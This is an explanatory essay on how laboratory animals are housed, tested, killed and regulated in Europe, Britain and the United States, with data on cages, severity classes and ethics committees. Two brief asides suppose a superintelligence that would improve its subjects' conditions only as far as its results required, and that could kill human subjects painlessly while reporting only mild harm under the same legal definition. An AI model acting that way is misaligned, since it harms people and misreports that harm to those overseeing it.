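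The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, moved the long-tailed macaque from vulnerable to endangered in 2022. The National Association for Biomedical Research, an American industry body, challenged the decision, alleging scientific errors and conflicts of interest. An internal IUCN investigation found some emotive language in the assessment but no breach of the conflict-of-interest policy. A new assessment in October 2025 estimated that wild populations had fallen by 50–70% over three decades and kept the species listed as endangered.

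The industry did not accept that result. NABR's press release *New review of long-tailed macaque population recommends two steps for accurate reassessment* (2025) cites a journal article that calls the population estimates behind the listing a serious underestimate, based on an unrealistic link between habitat and numbers. If the article is right, there are more macaques than the IUCN estimates, but their numbers could still have fallen steeply. An error in the method could affect both the population estimate and the estimated decline. NABR has a financial interest in the answer because its members need the monkeys. Fortune (2024) reports industry warnings that tight restrictions on the trade could end the use of the species in research and slow the development of medicines.

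People also threaten macaques by clearing their forests, catching them to keep as pets and abusing them for online videos, and nobody has clearly separated these losses from those due to laboratories. But Malene Friis Hansen, who co-wrote the 2025 assessment, told Mongabay that the price of research macaques had risen greatly in the previous five years and that this seemed to have driven illegal activity. Scientific demand made living macaques more valuable, which gave people a stronger reason to take them from the wild.

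Laboratories breed their own axolotls and could continue their work if the species died out in the wild. Researchers who study regeneration favour these Mexican salamanders because they can regrow lost limbs. The European Commission names them as an example of the "other amphibians" in its statistics, a group whose first uses rose from 6,775 in 2018 to 16,031 in 2023. Very few wild axolotls remain, all in the canals of Xochimilco in the south of Mexico City. Their numbers have fallen mainly because their lakes were drained and polluted and because introduced fish eat their young.

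## How laboratory animals are housed, experimented on and killed

A laboratory animal spends most of its life in a cage or tank, waiting for an experiment or recovering from one. The European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals sets minimum standards for this housing. Britain has its own rules, in the Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit's *Code of practice for the care and accommodation of animals* (2026), but for mice and macaques the main requirements are the same:

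| | Mouse | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest enclosure | 330 cm² of floor, 12 cm high | 2 m² of floor, 1.8 m high |
| Space per animal | 60–100 cm² of floor, depending on weight | 1 m³ up to the age of three, then 1.8 m³ |
| Company | A stable group | A stable group, and the mother for at least eight months; alone only in exceptional circumstances |
| Bedding | Bedding or a sleeping structure, plus nesting material for breeding mice | Bedding or a sleeping structure, in an enclosure with room to run, climb and jump |
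| Temperature | Suited to the species; no figure | Suited to the species; no figure |

Four mice of 25 grams each may share a floor of 330 cm², slightly more than half a sheet of A4 paper. Breeders may pack young mice more tightly for the short time between weaning and sale, with up to 50 in a cage of 1,500 cm². Two adult macaques may share 2 m², about the area of a single bed.

The law gives no temperature, but standard test guidelines put rodent rooms at about 22 °C, which is comfortable for people in laboratory coats. A resting mouse has to burn extra energy to keep warm much below 30 °C, so it relies on a nest and on other mice. According to *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022), the United States, probably the world's largest user of laboratory rodents, does not require shelter or nesting material for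 them.

Animal welfare is only one purpose of standards for keeping laboratory animals. *Bored at home?*, a review of attempts to improve rodent cages, attributes husbandry recommendations mainly to the wish to standardise experiments and meet basic needs such as food and water, and adds that saving money and staff time also matters. Some cages that counted as improved 25 years ago, such as those with a cardboard tube, now only meet the basic recommendations.

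### What standard cages do to rodents

Mice and rats cross electrified grids to reach a running wheel, and some mice may push weights heavier than themselves to get into larger and more varied cages. Cait and colleagues examined whether standard cages also damage rodents' health. They searched 10,094 publications for experiments that compared mice or rats in standard cages with others kept in the same social conditions but given additions such as wheels, nests or things to climb on. They found 214 usable studies with 6,495 animals.

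Most of these studies were about disease. Researchers gave the animals tumours or strokes, for example, and measured how ill they became. To combine measurements as different as tumour weight and maze performance, the team expressed each difference between the two kinds of housing in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual animals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

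| Condition | Studies | How much worse in standard cages |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 |
| Diseased arteries | 10 | 0.72 |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 |
| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 |
| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 |

The overall difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average animal in a standard cage was sicker than about 77% of the animals in better ones.

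Rodents in standard cages also died sooner. Across 38 studies, their risk of dying at any given time was 48% higher, and in the 15 studies that allowed the calculation, their median survival was about 9% shorter. These figures are compatible because the risk of death climbs steeply as rodents age, so an animal with a 48% higher risk faces the risk it would otherwise have faced when slightly older. The effect was about as large in animals that researchers had not made ill.

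Many of the underlying studies were weak. Only about a third reported that the people measuring the results did not know which cage an animal came from, and many counted each animal as an independent case when whole cages had received the treatment. Nine small studies had such extreme results that the team suspected similar studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. The difference remained substantial without those nine. The largest estimate they cite for bias from unblinded measurement is 0.19, which is too small to explain the difference.

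It is less clear which features of a cage matter. Two thirds of the studies did not describe their standard cages properly, and the size of the effect did not depend on what researchers had added to the better cages. In nearly half of the disease comparisons, they had added only a wheel. In 57 of the 71 studies that described their standard cages properly, those cages had neither nesting material nor shelter. A cage that follows current European rules may therefore do less harm than the standard cages in this analysis, though the rules do not require a wheel.

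### Clean mice and dirty mice

Most laboratory mice live behind barriers that keep out infections, with filtered air and sterilised food, water and bedding, because an outbreak could kill the animals during a study or change its results. But the immune system develops partly by fighting infections, and the immunologist David Masopust suspected that clean mice lacked some immune cells. While at Emory University, he trapped mice in a barn to compare with laboratory mice, according to Scientific American's *Lab Mice Are Poor Models of the Human Immune System*.

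In *Normalizing the environment recapitulates adult human immune traits in laboratory mice*, Beura and colleagues (2016) studied T cells, white blood cells that each recognise a particular invader. After an infection, some T cells remain as memory cells, which respond faster the next time. Adult humans have many kinds of memory T cells throughout the body. Clean laboratory mice, like newborn babies, lacked some of these kinds, but barn mice and pet-store mice had them.

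In clean mice, about 70% of the circulating killer T cells, which destroy infected cells, had never encountered their target, and about 5% showed signs of having been activated. In pet-store mice, 19% had never encountered their target and 47% showed signs of activation, according to *Leveraging mice with diverse microbial exposures for advances in osteoimmunology*, a later review.

Genes could have explained this, since pet-store mice are not inbred. The team therefore housed ordinary laboratory mice with pet-store mice so that they would catch the infections the pet-store mice carried. The laboratory mice developed the missing cells, and the pattern of active genes in their blood became less like a human newborn's and more like a human adult's. They also responded differently to new infections.

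In immunology, a mouse kept in a more natural environment can be a better model of an adult human, but disease is part of that environment. *The comparative immunology of wild and laboratory mice, Mus musculus domesticus* links the highly activated immune systems of wild mice to constant infection over lives that are often very short.

Researchers have since looked for ways to give mice more normal immune systems. *Rewilding catalyzes maturation of the humoral immune system* describes releasing laboratory mice into an outdoor enclosure, where they meet soil, weather and a more varied diet. That life may be better than one in a cage, though it is presumably riskier. *Soil-derived microbiota induces T regulatory cells and protect against mouse colitis* points out that outdoor enclosures are hard for other laboratories to copy and that the genes and past infections of pet-store mice are unknown.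 Its solution is a cheaper indoor version of natural exposure.

### Does good welfare make good science?

People who work with laboratory animals often say that good welfare makes good science. If that were always true, a keeper who cared only about the results would still have to treat its subjects well. The research on cages partly supports the claim, and the research on clean mice shows one of its limits.

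If treated and untreated mice live in equally bad cages, the comparison between them may still be sound. It misleads only if the treatment works differently in animals that live badly, and Cait and colleagues give examples where it does. A growth factor helped rats recover from strokes in better cages but not in standard ones, and some flu vaccines barely worked in mice from standard cages but gave much stronger protection to better-housed mice. Between 86% and 91% of drugs that seem to work in animals fail in human trials. Bad housing may be one reason, but the team acknowledges that their analysis cannot show that it is.

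Some researchers have worried that richer cages would make animals differ more from one another and their data noisier. Cait and colleagues found no sign of this. Identical cages also do not guarantee consistent results. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* cites an experiment that tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories with the same husbandry and methods. On six of the eight measures, the results still depended on the laboratory.

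The need for reliable data protects animals in some ways. A hungry, feverish or frightened animal gives unreliable readings, so laboratories have scientific as well as legal reasons to provide constant food and clean water, check every animal daily and train animals to accept handling. European rules require alarms to sound outside the animals' sensitive hearing range where possible.

In other cases, collecting the data requires worse conditions. Researchers may keep an animal alone to measure how much it eats or to protect an implanted device. Animals lived alone in nearly a third of the studies in the housing analysis. Researchers may also confine a rat for days in a small cage that collects its urine and droppings, or withhold its food. In brain research, laboratories often limit how much monkeys drink so that they will work for sips of juice. British laboratories can depart from the housing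 code for scientific reasons if an ethics body reviews the case and the government's regulator agrees.

Some experiments depend on animals suffering. Testing a cancer drug requires animals with cancer, and studying chronic stress requires stressed animals. Cait and colleagues suggest that standard cages are suitable only for this kind of research. Scientists' concern for their data cannot protect animals from harm that the experiment requires.

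Laboratories have also been slow to make changes that would probably have improved their results. Evidence against bare cages has accumulated for decades, yet among studies that described their standard cages, those published since 2010 were no more likely than earlier ones to provide nesting material or shelter. One reason is cost. Another may be that researchers rarely think about cages. *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* argues that those who do mostly assume the official guidelines were chosen because they are best for the animals.

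A superintelligence might notice much sooner that poor conditions were distorting its results. It would then have a reason to improve those conditions, but only as far as its results required.

### A safety test from first dose to dissection

A common experiment on laboratory animals is the repeated-dose toxicity test, which shows what a chemical does to an animal that receives it every day. European laboratories used animals for such tests about 54,000 times in 2023, and just over half of those tests lasted up to 28 days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a standard design for the 28-day test, which usually uses rats.

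The rats are young adults. They have at least five days to get used to the laboratory, and staff then assign them at random to four groups, each with at least five males and five females. Three groups receive the chemical at different doses, and the fourth, the control group, receives only the liquid in which the chemical is dissolved. Researchers choose a top dose that they expect to cause harm but not death or severe suffering. They hope the lowest dose will cause no harm.

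Every day for four weeks, a technician holds each rat and passes a tube down its throat to put the dose directly into its stomach. This ensures that every rat gets the intended amount, which mixing the chemical into food would not. Staff look for signs of illness at least once a day. Once a week they weigh the rats, measure how much they have eaten and examine each one outside its cage for tremors, an odd gait or changes in its fur. In the last week they test the rats' grip strength and their reactions to sound and touch.

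After the final dose, staff usually withhold food from the rats overnight, because a recent meal would alter their blood chemistry. They then take blood and kill the animals. They open and inspect each body and weigh organs such as the liver, kidneys, heart and brain. A pathologist examines thin slices of tissue under a microscope, starting with the control group and the top-dose group. If the livers of the top-dose rats look abnormal, the pathologist also examines livers from the lower-dose groups to find the dose at which the damage begins.

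The main result is the highest dose at which nothing harmful happened. Regulators divide such a dose by a safety factor, often 100, to estimate how much of a chemical people can safely take in. In some studies, researchers keep extra rats alive for two more weeks without the chemical to see whether the damage heals, and then dissect them too.

All 40 rats are killed, including the ten that never received the chemical. These control rats may be healthy, but the pathologist needs their organs to know what normal tissue looks like. For medicines, regulators usually want results from a second species that is not a rodent, which is one reason laboratories still use dogs and monkeys. In Britain, 88% of experimental procedures on primates in 2025 were for regulatory purposes, mainly safety tests, according to the Home Office.

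### How much the animals suffer

European law grades each procedure by the worst effects an animal is likely to experience, after researchers have done what they can to reduce them. Laboratories later report how severe the suffering actually was. The European Commission gives these figures for 2023:

| Severity class | What it means | Example | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | The animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes | A practice operation on a pig that staff kill before it wakes | 3.1% |
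| Mild | Brief, mild pain or distress, or no significant effect on wellbeing | Taking a small piece of ear or tail | 51.9% |
| Moderate | Brief moderate suffering or long-lasting mild suffering | Opening the skull under anaesthesia, with pain relief afterwards | 36.3% |
| Severe | Severe suffering or long-lasting moderate suffering | A tumour that spreads and eventually kills | 8.7% |

The classes combine intensity with duration, so a long mild pain can count as much as a short moderate one. Two days without food is moderate for an adult rat, while less than a day can be mild. The directive lists long toxicity tests as moderate if the researchers do not intend the animals to die of the chemical.

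About 703,000 uses were severe in 2023. The share of uses that were severe has fallen from 10.9% in 2018. The largest numbers were in research on animal diseases (93,931), basic research on the nervous system (88,292) and potency tests on batches of vaccines and similar products (83,179). In one kind of potency test, researchers vaccinate some animals and then infect them along with unvaccinated ones. If the vaccine works, only the unvaccinated animals fall ill.

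Some less common uses are usually severe. To make antibodies by the ascites method, technicians inject antibody-producing tumour cells into a mouse's abdomen, which swells with fluid that they draw off. Laboratories, almost all of them in France, used mice this way 35,981 times, and 95% of these uses were severe. The same kind of antibody can be produced without animals. Tests to find the dose or concentration that kills half the animals were severe for 61% of the rodents used.

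Research intended to benefit animals is not always gentler than other research. Research on animal diseases tops the list, and 62% of the amphibians used in research on protecting species suffered severely. The Commission does not describe those amphibian studies, but they were probably about infectious diseases that threaten wild amphibians. A keeper who wanted to preserve a species might also have reason to make some of its members ill, in order to study a disease that threatens the rest.

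Britain classed 1.3% of its experiments in 2025 as severe, a much smaller share than the 8.7% in the European figures. The European Commission advises against comparing countries in this way, because a country that does more safety testing will probably report more severe suffering. The mix of research explains some of the gap. For example, Britain made no antibodies by the ascites method in 2025. But excluding that method from the European figures lowers the severe share only to 8.3%, and excluding batch potency tests as well lowers it to 7.7%.

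The gap also exists within a single field. British laboratories carried out about 170,000 procedures for basic research on the nervous system. At the European rate of 13.9%, nearly 24,000 of them would have been severe, more than the roughly 17,000 severe experiments Britain reported across all fields. British researchers may do gentler experiments or stop them earlier, or they may rate the same suffering as less severe.

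Britain's figure fell from 3.4% in 2024 to 1.3% a year later, and the number of severe experiments fell by almost two thirds. The Home Office does not explain why. Experimental practice across a country is unlikely to change that quickly. It seems more plausible that a few large projects ended or that grading changed. Under British rules, an experiment is graded severe if the animal is found dead, unless someone can make an informed judgment that it did not suffer severely beforehand, so handling these cases differently could change the total. The 1.3% is therefore weak evidence that British laboratory animals suffer much less than those elsewhere.

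None of these figures includes suffering from ordinary life in a cage. The Home Office says its grades leave out harm from housing and transport. Cait and colleagues argue that keeping a rodent in a standard cage should count as a procedure and, in Europe, be classed as moderate. If regulators agreed, many rodents now classed as mild would move to moderate.

### Why most animals are killed

The severity classes measure suffering, so a painless death does not raise an animal's class. A mouse that loses a piece of its ear and later dies painlessly can still be classed as mild. Under the European legal definition quoted in Speaking of Research's *Animal research regulations in the EU*, killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues does not count as a procedure. If a superintelligence adopted the same standard for humans, it could kill all of its subjects painlessly and still report only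 mild harm.

Researchers often kill animals because they need their tissue. The toxicity test depends on dissection, and so does much research on the brain, where scientists want to see which cells have changed. Scans and blood samples can replace some of this work, but they cannot yet show everything a slice of tissue can.

Animals that survive an experiment are often of little use for another. A rat that has received one drug may react differently to the next, which would undo the uniformity that breeders worked for. European law also limits reuse so that animals don't suffer repeatedly. An animal can generally be reused only if its earlier procedure was no worse than moderate, it has fully recovered, and the next procedure will not be severe. In 2023, only about 1.3% of uses involved an animal that had already been through an experiment. Horses kept for their blood are an exception because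 they can supply it repeatedly.

Keeping an unwanted animal takes up a cage that the next study could use, and continuing to care for an old mouse usually costs more than replacing it. Homes outside the laboratory are available for only a few animals, and some animals are too ill to keep. If an animal is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain after an experiment, European law requires the laboratory to kill it.

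Humane endpoints are also meant to spare animals pain. A humane endpoint is a sign, chosen in advance, at which researchers will stop the experiment for an animal, usually by killing it. In a cancer study, the sign might be a tumour of a certain size, the loss of a fifth of the animal's body weight, or being too weak to reach food. The animal then dies before the worst stage of the disease. Researchers need to know how the disease progresses to choose the sign, because one that appears too early may end the study before it has answered its question.

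An early endpoint can also improve the data, since tissue from a freshly killed animal is in better condition than tissue from one that died overnight. But researchers don't learn how long the animal would have lived. If that was what they wanted to know, they have to show that an earlier sign reliably predicts death. Endpoints also fail if nobody is there to see the sign. The legal minimum is one check a day, and an animal can deteriorate badly between checks.

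Under EU law, as summarised in EU Monitor's *Directive 2010/63*, the person who kills a laboratory animal must have the necessary skills and limit its pain and distress. The directive allows only an overdose of anaesthetic for a conscious primate, but for rodents it also allows gases and quick physical methods. The physical methods can cause almost instant unconsciousness, but this depends on the skill of the person using them.

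Carbon dioxide is the most disputed of these methods. It is cheap, leaves no drug in the tissue, and lets a technician kill many mice at once without handling each one. But at high concentrations it forms an acid on the moist surfaces of the nose and eyes, which hurts. The directive therefore requires laboratories to raise the concentration gradually, so that rodents lose consciousness before the gas becomes painful.

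Critics reply that a slow rise in carbon dioxide replaces pain with fear, because the gas causes a feeling of suffocation at levels too low to cause unconsciousness. Rats and mice given a way out of the chamber in experiments generally left while they still could, even when that meant abandoning food. Defenders answer that the distress is brief and that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Injecting an overdose means catching and restraining every animal, and rodents also try to avoid some anaesthetic gases, though usually less strongly.

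There is good evidence that rodents find carbon dioxide unpleasant. It is less clear what a laboratory should use instead when it has hundreds of mice to kill, as many do because of overbreeding. Distress at the moment of death counts towards the severity class of an animal in an experiment, but surplus animals are not in experiments, so the severity figures would not show any distress they felt when killed.

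## How the three Rs and the law limit what is done

In most rich countries, a scientist who wants to experiment on a monkey needs permission. Whoever gives it usually starts from three principles, which scientists call the three Rs: replacing animals with other methods, reducing the number used, and refining their treatment to lessen suffering.

The principles came out of a project of the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare (UFAW), a British charity. In 1954 its head, Charles Hume, had the idea for a general study of how to make experiments more humane, and UFAW gave the job to William Russell, a zoologist, and Rex Burch, a microbiologist. Russell (2005) writes in *The Three Rs* that neither man could later remember exactly when they thought of the three Rs. Russell announced them at a symposium in 1957, and he and Burch set them out in full in *The Principles of Humane Experimental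 Technique* (1959).

### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Replacement means using material that cannot feel in place of a conscious animal. Virologists, for example, once depended on live animals to grow viruses but later learned to use cultured cells. At the 1957 symposium the virologist Kingsley Sanders argued that his field would have made no progress without this change. Replacement doesn't always save an animal's life, because Russell and Burch also recognised "relative" replacement, in which a researcher kills an animal painlessly and experiments on its tissue, or operates on an anaesthetised animal that never wakes.

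Reduction means using fewer animals to obtain information "of a given amount and precision", a definition that *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* quotes from the 1959 book. An experiment that uses fewer animals and gives a vaguer answer does not qualify. How many animals a researcher needs depends mostly on how much they vary. For a comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is

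n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where n is the number of animals in each group, d is the smallest difference the researcher wants to be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose a drug makes tumours 200 milligrams lighter on average, and tumour weights have a standard deviation of 200 milligrams. The researcher needs about 16 mice per group. If more uniform mice or better measurements bring the standard deviation down to 150 milligrams, about nine will do.

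Using too few animals in an experiment also wastes them all, because the results cannot answer the question being studied. Russell reports that the statistician Michael Festing checked a large number of biomedical papers and found many elementary errors in design and analysis, some serious enough to invalidate whole experiments.

Refinement means any decrease in how often or how severely researchers hurt the animals they still use. Examples include painkillers after surgery, humane endpoints, and gentler ways of testing an animal's genes. In European Commission data on about six million genetically altered animals, laboratories tested around 80% by methods that do no extra harm, such as using the scrap of ear left over from marking.

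The three Rs can conflict. Using the same animal in two experiments reduces the number of animals used but makes that animal suffer twice. A more basic limitation is that all three take the purpose of the experiment as given. A researcher can follow them perfectly while pursuing a trivial question, because they don't require anyone to judge whether the answer is worth the harm, though some legal systems do.

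### What European law forbids

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010) covers live vertebrates, mammal foetuses in the last third of their development, and cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. It excludes insects, worms and crabs, so it does not restrict what geneticists do to fruit flies. It also excludes ordinary farming and veterinary practice.

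The permitted purposes include basic research, medicine, product safety, protection of the environment, preservation of species, training and forensic work. For these purposes, the directive turns the three Rs into duties. A laboratory may not use live animals if EU law recognises another method of getting the same result. Where it needs animals, it must choose the procedure that uses the fewest, hurts them least and involves the species least able to suffer, as long as the results are likely to be satisfactory.

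Two legal limits go further than the three Rs. The first bans procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold, so the law permits severe pain that is brief, and lasting pain that is not severe. An experiment classed as severe does not automatically break the law.

The other limit is a near-ban on experiments on great apes, which the directive justifies by their closeness to humans and their advanced social skills. Laboratories may still use other primates, but only for basic research, preservation of a species, or work on debilitating or potentially fatal human conditions, and only if the work cannot be done with any other kind of animal.

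An exception clause lets a government temporarily suspend either limit. To allow the use of great apes, it must believe that the research is essential to preserve the species or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a disease that kills or disables people. To allow lasting severe pain, it needs "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". The government must immediately inform the European Commission, which consults a committee of national representatives and then either approves the exception for a fixed period or orders the government to end it.

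No government used the clause in the directive's first ten years. This is fairly good evidence that European laboratories did not use great apes, since a laboratory could not plausibly report a chimpanzee as another species. It is weaker evidence about pain, because whoever evaluates a project also judges whether the suffering is likely to last and whether drugs could relieve it. An optimistic evaluator could approve a borderline experiment as merely severe, and the records would show no exception.

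### British licences and American committees

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires three kinds of licence: one for the institution, covering its buildings and staff, one for each project, specifying what researchers may do to which animals, and one for each person who carries out procedures, showing that they are trained. Britain amended the Act to follow the EU directive while it was still a member, so the two laws cover much the same animals and limit pain in much the same way.

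The Act gives extra protection to cats, dogs, horses and primates. Anyone who wants to use them must show that no other species is suitable. This sets a higher standard for each project but does not cap the total. According to Home Office figures, British experiments on these species rose by 7% in 2025, to 17,317, while experiments as a whole fell by 8%. Procedures on dogs rose by 9% to 2,889, and those on primates by 15% to 2,236. Pigs do not get this extra protection, although there is little reason to think they suffer less than dogs.

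The main American law, the Animal Welfare Act, does not cover mice, rats and birds bred for research, or fish and other cold-blooded animals. The Department of Agriculture had excluded these mice, rats and birds by regulation since the early 1970s. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to cover them, but research organisations lobbied against the change, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act.

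The Act sets standards of housing and veterinary care for the animals it covers, and requires researchers to consider alternatives to painful procedures. They must also relieve pain unless they have a scientific reason not to. But the Act sets no limit on how much pain an experiment may cause, and does not ban the use of great apes. It also gives the department no authority over the design of experiments, and leaves the approval of each one to a committee at the institution proposing it.

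Federally funded laboratories must also follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, including mice. Pippin, Bailey and Kennedy argue in *Institutional animal care and use committees* that even so, nobody has to consider alternatives to painful procedures for animals outside the Act. They favour replacing animals, and the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal experiments, has publicised their paper. A private company that uses only mice and takes no federal money may fall under neither the Act nor the policy, though some such companies volunteer for outside accreditation.

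| | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals covered | Vertebrates and cephalopods | Vertebrates and cephalopods | Under the Act, some warm-blooded animals; with federal funding, all vertebrates |
| Mice bred for research | Covered | Covered | Outside the Act |
| Who approves a project | A public authority or a body it appoints | The Home Office | A committee at the institution |
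| Ceiling on pain | No severe pain that lasts and cannot be relieved | Much the same | None |
| Great apes | Banned, with an exception clause | No licences | No ban in the Act |

### One proposal in front of a committee

Suppose a researcher at a European university wants to know whether a new compound slows the growth of a cancer in mice. She plans to give three groups of 20 mice different doses, leave a fourth group of 20 untreated, and record how long each mouse survives. Most of the 80 mice will die of their tumours.

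She begins with an application, in which she explains why the work matters, why it needs animals, how she decided how many to use, how she will relieve pain and when she will kill a mouse to spare it pain. She also writes a plain-language summary, which the government will publish without her name. Her university's animal-welfare body, made up of people responsible for the animals' care and at least one scientist, can advise her on the three Rs.

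The application then goes to project evaluation, in which an authority or committee weighs the expected harm against the expected benefit. The evaluators first look for other ways to get the answer. Tumour cells in a dish could show whether the compound kills cancer cells, but not whether it reaches a tumour through the blood or damages the liver. The evaluators may conclude that the applicant needs mice but should test the compound on cells first and drop the weakest dose.

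A statistician on the committee may then point out that 16 mice per group are enough to detect the difference the researcher hopes to find. With three groups instead of four, the experiment now needs 48 mice.

Her plan to record survival would harm the animals most. Letting tumours spread until they kill the mice puts the experiment in the severe class. If she instead measures tumour size and kills each mouse when its tumour reaches a set limit, the experiment may count as moderate. She would lose the survival times, and she might object that doctors care about survival, not tumour size. The committee would have to decide whether tumour size predicts survival well enough.

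The last step is to decide whether what she may learn justifies moderate suffering in 48 mice. The directive requires an assessment of whether the expected outcome justifies the harm, "taking into account ethical considerations", and whether the work may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment, but it gives no formula. The benefit is hard to predict, especially as most drugs that seem to work in animals fail in people, whereas the harm is nearly certain. Two reasonable committees could reach different decisions without either having made a mistake.

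The authority has 40 working days to decide, or 55 if the project is complicated. If it approves, she may work for up to five years within the authorised number of animals and severity class. Any change that could make things worse for the mice needs another evaluation. If her experiment had stayed in the severe class, the authority would also have had to assess afterwards whether it achieved its aims and how much harm it did.

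The evaluators may be her colleagues. In France and Belgium, many evaluation committees are local, and some serve a single institution. Their members are supposed to step aside when the committee discusses their own work. In Britain she would need the approval of her university's ethics body before the Home Office considered a licence. In the United States a committee at her own university would decide. If the university took federal money, the committee would have at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist with experience of animal research, a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the university.

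### Whether two committees agree

Because so much depends on judgement, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested whether different American committees judge the same proposal alike. For *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001), they recruited a random sample of 50 committees. Each submitted the last three proposals it had reviewed on animal behaviour, and another committee in the sample then reviewed each one. The second committee could approve a proposal, approve it with conditions, ask for more information before deciding, or reject it.

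The two committees' decisions on the 150 proposals were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved of a proposal, the other usually approved it. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* (2001), a summary of the study in the journal *Animal Welfare*, adds that agreement was no better than chance even for the more severe experiments. The second committees tended to be harsher than the first, which Plous and Herzog acknowledged might explain some, but not all, of the disagreement.

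Chance agreement between committees means that one committee's verdict doesn't help predict another's, so whether an experiment goes ahead, and in what form, may depend on where the researcher works. Critics of animal research have compared these results to a coin toss, which is slightly misleading because chance agreement doesn't mean that half of all proposals fail. If two committees each approved 80% of proposals by lottery, they would agree 68% of the time, both approving 64% and both rejecting 4%.

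The study covered only behavioural research and is now 25 years old. Little research since then could confirm or overturn it. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, a later review, found very few studies of how well such committees work, all from a handful of research groups.

Committees could also agree with each other and still approve bad experiments. Taken together, the reviewers in Plous and Herzog's study found 61% of the proposals hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. For *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence* (2016), Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues checked applications to the Swiss authorities for seven basic precautions against bias, such as assigning animals to groups at random. Only 2% to 19% of applications mentioned any given precaution.

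Researchers may take precautions that they do not write down. But an authority that does not know whether an experiment is sound cannot properly judge its benefit, and so cannot weigh the benefit against the harm. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a review of studies of such committees, found that members were less likely to discuss whether an experiment was scientifically valid. It notes that several countries, including the United States and Canada, do not require committees to assess scientific validity.

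### Refusals and revisions

European authorities rarely refuse a project. Between 2018 and 2022 they made 78,487 decisions and turned down 3,725 applications, or 4.7%. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2020) gives figures by country for 2017, when Britain was still a member of the EU. Britain refused none of 587 applications, France none of 3,708 and Germany none of 3,800. Italy, Hungary and Poland accounted for 464 of the 522 refusals in the EU. The quality of proposals is unlikely to vary enough between Italy and Germany to explain this gap, so the countries probably differ in how they handle weak applications, or at least in how they count them.

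The European Commission defends low refusal rates in the usual way, saying that applicants generally improve their proposals during review and sometimes withdraw them before a formal refusal. The cancer researcher's proposal above would count as an approval, although the review spared 32 mice and made the experiment milder for the rest. Researchers may also avoid proposing experiments they expect a committee to reject.

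Some evidence supports this defence. Many decisions took longer than 40 days, and countries commonly explained that authorities had to ask applicants for more information, often because the applicants had not considered the three Rs adequately. Hau, Carlsson and Hagelin read the minutes of Swedish ethics committees' meetings and concluded in 2001 that the committees had influenced experiments.

But nobody has compared first drafts with approved projects across Europe, so it is unclear how many animals these revisions spare or how much pain they prevent. The defence also only partly answers Plous and Herzog, because committees that disagree about which proposals are acceptable may well disagree about what to change.

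### Inspections and penalties

An approved plan protects animals only if researchers follow it. Each year, countries must under the directive inspect at least a third of the institutions that use animals and every institution with primates. An "appropriate proportion" of the inspections must be unannounced.

Most countries inspected enough laboratories between 2018 and 2022, but the European Commission found that Greece, Croatia and Portugal apparently fell short in all five years. About a third of inspections across the EU and Norway were unannounced, down from around 40% in the previous five years. In 2022, 91% of Austrian inspections were unannounced, while Estonia, Greece, Croatia, Norway and Portugal announced every visit. Cyprus, Latvia and Malta reported no inspections that year.

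Of the 28 countries, 20 reported that inspectors had found breaches of the rules over the five years. The most widespread was poor record-keeping, which 17 countries reported, while 12 reported cages or rooms that did not meet the legal standard. Nine reported that laboratories had used more animals than they were allowed. Six reported cases in which researchers failed to give pain relief or reduce discomfort, and six reported unauthorised experiments.

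The consequences were usually mild. Authorities mostly issued warnings or told laboratories to fix the problem by a set date. Twelve countries took legal action, usually fines, and four prosecuted somebody. The maximum fine was €25,000 in Germany and €3,500 in Slovakia.

Withdrawing a project's authorisation is one of the strongest measures, and the authorities did this only 57 times in five years, about once for every 1,300 of the 74,762 projects they approved in that time. Germany accounted for 29 of the withdrawals and the Netherlands for 17, though some of the Dutch ones only replaced an old authorisation with a new one. The authorities also withdrew or suspended the authorisations of 61 institutions, some of which had stopped working with animals.

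These low numbers could mean that laboratories obey the rules or that inspectors miss the worst breaches. Several countries said that inspections mostly found compliance and that most faults were small. Ireland and Sweden reported that laboratories sometimes report their own faults. But Sweden also warned that better inspections might find more problems, and a country that announces every visit cannot easily know how its laboratories behave on other days. The rules clearly affect what researchers do, if only because researchers spend so much effort on applications, but it is much less certain how often they break the rules.

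### Public campaigns and the first laws

Britain passed the first national law on animal experiments, the Cruelty to Animals Act, in 1876. Two years earlier, a French psychiatrist, Valentin Magnan, had injected absinthe into dogs in front of a medical meeting in Norwich. The protest that followed led to a prosecution and helped start a national campaign, whose best-known leader was the writer Frances Power Cobbe. The government set up a Royal Commission and then introduced a bill.

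Charles Darwin and several physiologists backed their own, milder bill in 1875, partly to head off a stricter one. Doctors then successfully lobbied to weaken the government's bill. The resulting Act required a licence for painful experiments on vertebrates and generally required anaesthesia, but allowed exceptions where it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Cobbe considered the Act a betrayal and went on to demand a complete ban. The Act gave special protection to dogs, cats, horses, donkeys and mules, and Britain's current list is similar, with primates added.

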